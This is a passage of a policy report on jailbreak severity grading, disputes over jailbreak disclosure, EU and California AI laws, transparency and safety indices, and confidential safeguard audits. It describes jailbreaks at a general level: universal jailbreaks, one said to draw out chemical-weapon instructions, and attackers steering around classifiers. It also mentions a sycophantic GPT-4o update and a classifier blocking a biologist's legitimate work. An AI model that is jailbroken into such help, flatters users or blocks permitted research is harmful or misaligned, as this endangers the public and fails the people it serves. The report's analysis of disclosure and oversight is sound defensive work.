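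But if the baseline rises whenever a developer releases a model with weak safeguards, developers benefit from the industry's carelessness. Suppose five developers release models that can find a new kind of flaw, all with weak safeguards. Each could say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because attackers can get the same help from the other four, even though the five together have made attackers much stronger. To avoid this, the baseline has to leave out abilities that other developers are trying to block. Anthropic's comparison for the Amazon finding meets this condition, since Anthropic says the other models needed no jailbreak.

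Even then, one developer that doesn't try to prevent jailbreaks can lower the scores for everyone, because an attacker's best option is often the least protected model that can do the task. FAR.AI found numerous universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A score of zero can also become too low over time. A technique that gets nothing special out of Fable 5 might get something dangerous out of a more capable successor. Developers should therefore keep old jailbreaks, including the harmless ones, and retest them on each new model.

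### Has anyone adopted it?

Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft when it published the details in July. It has since used the grade "critical" in its own reports on Fable. Other developers and the US government appear not to have formally adopted the scale by early December, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped to draft it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an October comparison of eight open-weight systems, instead measures how far an answer legitimises harm and how far it enables it. It covers 11 kinds of hazard, while the CJS scale covers only cybersecurity and so has no level for a jailbreak that draws out instructions for a chemical weapon.

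### Disputes over reporting

A severity scale is useful only if reports reach somebody who will apply it. Barton-Cooper, who works at the research training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026) that researchers often have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for doing so, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

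To report a jailbreak concerning biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers could not discuss a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company had fixed it. It was also unclear whether a researcher who reported an attack to one company could warn others whose models were vulnerable to it.

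Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it gives it to attackers. Once the problem is fixed, that argument is much weaker, and a secrecy agreement with no end date mostly protects the company's reputation. Software companies have usually managed with an embargo of a few months.

Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which it opened when Fable 5 returned, is closer to that model. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing a date with Anthropic, but Anthropic does not pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to pressure after the suspension and want the same openness for reports of other dangers.

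Google has said that disclosure programmes aren't the right answer for jailbreaks, because jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Deep weaknesses may need that work, but the experiments on rapid response suggest that a developer can often block a particular family of attacks within days. Even if a fix takes a year, the developer is better off knowing about the attack.

Some warnings about attacks have reportedly gone unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A small safety team might have missed the message. Another possible reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, is that a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company later.

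They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long each fix took. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports about AI models through CERT/CC's existing process.

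Such a body would still have to solve the problems raised by a dispute that became public in early December. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report, describes a researcher who had worked with CERT/CC on seven jailbreaks, two of which affected Claude. The researcher says Anthropic marked them "resolved", but one later worked again with the same prompts, and Anthropic did not answer messages about it. CERT/CC lists ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek among the other services that jailbreak affected. Anthropic appears not to have responded publicly by 5 December.

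The claim is hard to assess from outside. The jailbreaks reportedly produced recipes for petrol bombs and illegal drugs and advice on enriching uranium, but it is unclear which Claude model the researcher retested or whether the answers went beyond what can be found in a library. "Resolved" could mean either that Anthropic had fixed the problem or that it had judged it too small to fix. A developer could prevent this confusion by telling whoever reported the problem which meaning it intended, and by rerunning the reported prompts after each update.

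## What outsiders can check

Disclosure, verification and enforcement are different things, and each can exist without the others. When a developer marks a reported jailbreak "resolved", that is disclosure, and others can believe it or not. If the researcher who found the jailbreak reruns the prompts and they no longer work, someone outside the company has partly verified the claim. Enforcement is the power to make the company act, for example by answering questions, changing the model or paying a fine. A regulator might fine a company for failing to publish a document and still not know whether the document the company then publishes is true.

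### How much checking each kind of claim gets

| Claim | What developers disclose | Who has tested it | Who can compel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Programme rules, but often not the members | Applicants and customers, one case at a time | The US government, which used export controls in June |
| Capacity is short | Limits, prices and dates | Users see the limits, but apparently no outsider has checked the cause | Consumer regulators at most |
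| How conversations are handled | Retention periods and training rules | Courts and data protection authorities, in a few disputes | The same courts and authorities |
| Safeguards are strong | Test results in system cards | Government institutes, hired testers and independent researchers | The European Commission, since August 2026 |
| Faults get repaired quickly | Dates for some incidents | Occasionally the person who reported the fault | Regulators, for the most serious incidents |

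Outsiders have tested safeguards more than other aspects of a release, partly because anyone with an account can try a prompt and see how the model responds. Someone who reaches a usage limit has no comparable way to check whether the developer is really short of computing capacity.

Data handling is covered by the strongest laws but gets little routine checking. Nobody can tell from a chat window whether a deleted conversation still exists, and much of what the public knows about OpenAI's stored logs came out because publishers sued.

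### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* lists the basic duties. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models pose a risk of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and they must assess and reduce its risks. They must also report serious incidents, such as a death or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure, to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

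Most of these developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. By December 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

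The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and can fine a company just for refusing to hand over information, wherever the company is based (The Next Web). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can commission outside experts to evaluate a model, with access to source code. This gives it strong power to verify, because it chooses the tester and the developer can't lawfully refuse.

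The public gets much less information than the AI Office. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) notes that the Act requires little public disclosure from model developers beyond the summary of training data. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing other documents they prepare. A hospital choosing between two models may therefore learn little from the Act directly, even if the AI Office has extensive documentation on both.

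### California's transparency law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring developers to publish more but giving the state less power over the model. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (BillTrack50).

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out four main duties:

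1. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
2. Publish a report before releasing a new frontier model.
3. Send the state assessments of catastrophic risk.
4. Report critical safety incidents to the state.

The framework must cover areas such as internal governance, security for unreleased weights and incident response, and the developer must review it every year. Each model's report gives the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

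The law firm ZwillGen summarises a critical safety incident as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. Most of the disputes over Fable 5 fall outside that description. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have qualified if Anthropic was right that it gave attackers nothing new, and a classifier blocking a biologist's work certainly wouldn't.

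The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The public can't read the incident reports or developers' assessments of risks from their own use of their models, because both are exempt from requests under the state's public records law (CalMatters). From 1 January 2027, the state must issue yearly summaries of incidents without company names, and the attorney general must publish summaries of whistleblowers' reports (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). These summaries could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which developer has the most.

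SB 53 also requires a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is probably the law's most important effect. The duty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is hard to break. In the text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature states that safety will depend on developers taking "due care" as well as on transparency.

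### One framework for two laws

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to address both laws. The document is the framework that SB 53 requires in California, and a public summary of a safety and security framework under the Code of Practice in the EU. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying in the EU, and its American operating company is responsible for complying in California.

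The document describes OpenAI's process for handling incidents. OpenAI may learn of one from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, then look for the cause and contain the damage. They also check whether the law requires a report. OpenAI gives no target times for these steps and no count of past incidents.

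OpenAI also writes a report on each covered model. For its most capable models in the EU, it decides at least every six months whether the report needs updating. It doesn't have to update the report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. It says it "may" seek advice from outside experts, so readers can't assume that anyone independent has checked a given model.

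Outsiders can find some gaps by comparing documents. The Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's framework, as published in May, has no such tier for cyberattacks, because its top tier is in effect the Critical level, which GPT-6 Astra has already reached. The framework also lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as a systemic risk but sets no tiers for it, because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory. OpenAI may have given the Commission a fuller or newer version of the framework.

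OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework includes an explicit rule on halting development at the Critical level, but the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy SB 53, does not. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework partly goes beyond what the law requires. California would probably find it harder to penalise OpenAI for breaking the halting rule than for breaching the Frontier Governance Framework.

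### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academic and non-profit groups have tried to compare developers. The most recent Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, measures only what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, giving a point for each satisfactory disclosure. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent.

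Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into taking part.

The table shows the total and the percentage of questions met in four areas:

| Developer | Total out of 100 | Release process | Safeguards trained into the model | Usage data | Monitoring after release |
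|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 75% | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Google | 41 | 88% | 40% | 0% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 63% | 80% | 20% | 71% |
| xAI | 14 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the test was harder. The researchers kept only nine of the previous year's questions unchanged and made several others stricter. Some companies also withdrew information they had once published.

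On privacy, the index covers whether a company trains on users' data, how it informs them, and its policy on keeping and deleting data. OpenAI earned the point for retention and deletion, but Anthropic did not, because it didn't make clear how a deletion request would affect the training data for current and future models.

Seven of the 13 companies described the stages of a model's release. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone special access and roughly how many users had it.

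The results on misuse are weaker. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked, but no company published the code and prompts others would need to repeat such tests. Anthropic was the only company to meet the criteria for all five questions on acceptable use, one of which asks for statistics on how often a company enforces its rules.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than the leading developers do. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and its models are less attractive to attackers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. The index covers models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so it doesn't cover what the companies disclosed about Fable 5 or Astra.

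Products built on these models can be even harder to assess. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 43% of safety information was missing for chat agents and 64% for agents that operate a web browser.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges conduct as well as disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in their own areas of expertise, deciding for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute averaged their grades. These are the overall results, along with the three areas closest to release decisions:

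| Developer | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
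| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The companies' order is more informative than the small gaps between adjacent scores, such as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba. The evidence stops six days before Fable 5's launch, so the grades don't cover its suspension or later events.

The index reveals little about privacy. Its privacy indicator covers whether a company trains on users' data by default and whether customers can run its best model on their own machines. It leaves out how long companies keep conversations and who reads them. All nine companies train on users' data by default, with some exceptions for businesses. The index has no indicator for staged release. It covers misuse more fully, with indicators on outside testing, bug bounties, past incidents and whether users can remove safeguards by training the model further.

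Some indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety. A company's evidence sheet records whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A careful developer could reasonably decline to do either.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Its reviewers found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Google DeepMind and OpenAI used outside testers but paid some of them. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing finished.

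The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The Commission's new powers, which began a month later, may become that replacement in Europe, but they are too new to judge.

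### Figures that would settle disputes

Four figures would help settle many of the arguments about recent launches, and no major developer appears to publish any of them regularly.

**Misses in live traffic.** Developers publish how often attacks succeed in tests, but not how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use. They can't count these misses directly because the classifier didn't flag them, but they could estimate the number by having people check a random sample of the requests it allowed.

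The sample would have to be large. Suppose reviewers check 30,000 allowed requests and find no harmful ones. The true share is then probably below one in 10,000, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule of thumb, but that could still mean 10,000 misses on a service that allows 100 million requests. Reviewers could find more by concentrating on requests that the classifier nearly blocked. But a good jailbreak makes a harmful request look safe, so the worst misses may be among the requests that seemed least suspicious. The developer would also need stored conversations to sample, and there are none under zero data retention.

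Outsiders can work out the time from report to fix for a few famous cases. DeepSeek closed its open database about half an hour after Wiz contacted it, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic took about three weeks to bring Fable 5 back with a classifier for Amazon's jailbreak, though negotiations with the government accounted for some of that time. OpenAI told the institute that it could quickly return to an earlier model worldwide, as it had done in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o too flattering, but it didn't say how long this takes.

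Such cases attracted unusual attention, so they are a poor guide to a company's usual speed. Useful figures would give the typical time and the slowest tenth for each level of severity, with a fixed definition of the start and finish. A company can look fast while the attack still works if it starts counting when it confirms a fault and stops when it marks the report "resolved".

**False positives by profession.** A developer would need to know its users' professions to break down an average fallback rate by field, and asking everyone would create another privacy problem. It could instead recruit volunteers from each field or, after each change to a classifier, run a fixed set of ordinary tasks written by virologists, nurses and security engineers.

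**Staff readings of stored conversations.** Anthropic could publish how many conversations staff opened each month, how many customers they came from, and how often staff found real misuse. It should be able to count them easily, because it logs every time an employee opens a conversation covered by its 30-day rule. The promise of limited access would look much stronger if staff opened 200 conversations out of a billion, but customers would have good reason to object if staff opened 200,000 and acted on 50.

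To assess the dispute over launch pressure, outsiders would need different figures, such as how much of a developer's chip capacity was in use and how much computing power its safeguards used each week. They could then see whether the company cut back its monitoring during a shortage.

### Secrecy and confidential audits

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. An attacker who knows a classifier's exact threshold, or which attacks currently get past it, can plan around it. A full list of organisations with access to Mythos would show thieves whose accounts to steal. Stored conversations contain customers' secrets, and publishing the details of an unusual false positive could identify a laboratory even without its name.

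These reasons apply to some facts much more than others. A monthly count of staff readings is almost useless to an attacker, and so is the median time to fix a fault if the company publishes it after the fixes. A company can also often describe a safeguard in general terms without weakening it. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies in their index described how they protect model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

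Where publishing the details really would be dangerous, an auditor could examine them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion. For example, the auditor could sample requests the safeguards allowed, rerun old jailbreaks, and check the log of when staff read user data against the company's promises. The Frontier Model Forum already describes outside testing and structured safety documentation as ways to assess safeguards, so this would extend existing practice.

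Confidential audits have their own risks. An auditor with access to conversations is another supplier that hackers can break into, as they did at Mixpanel and Mercor. An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract may soften its findings, and a strict confidentiality agreement that protects customers can also keep bad results from the public. An auditor appointed by the AI Office would avoid much of this conflict of interest, but the Commission might still not publish its findings.

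An agreement could guard against this by requiring a short public statement whatever the result. The statement would disclose who paid, what the auditor could see, which claims it checked and whether each was accurate. It should also mention anything the developer refused to show, since an auditor that saw only selected logs can't vouch for the rest.
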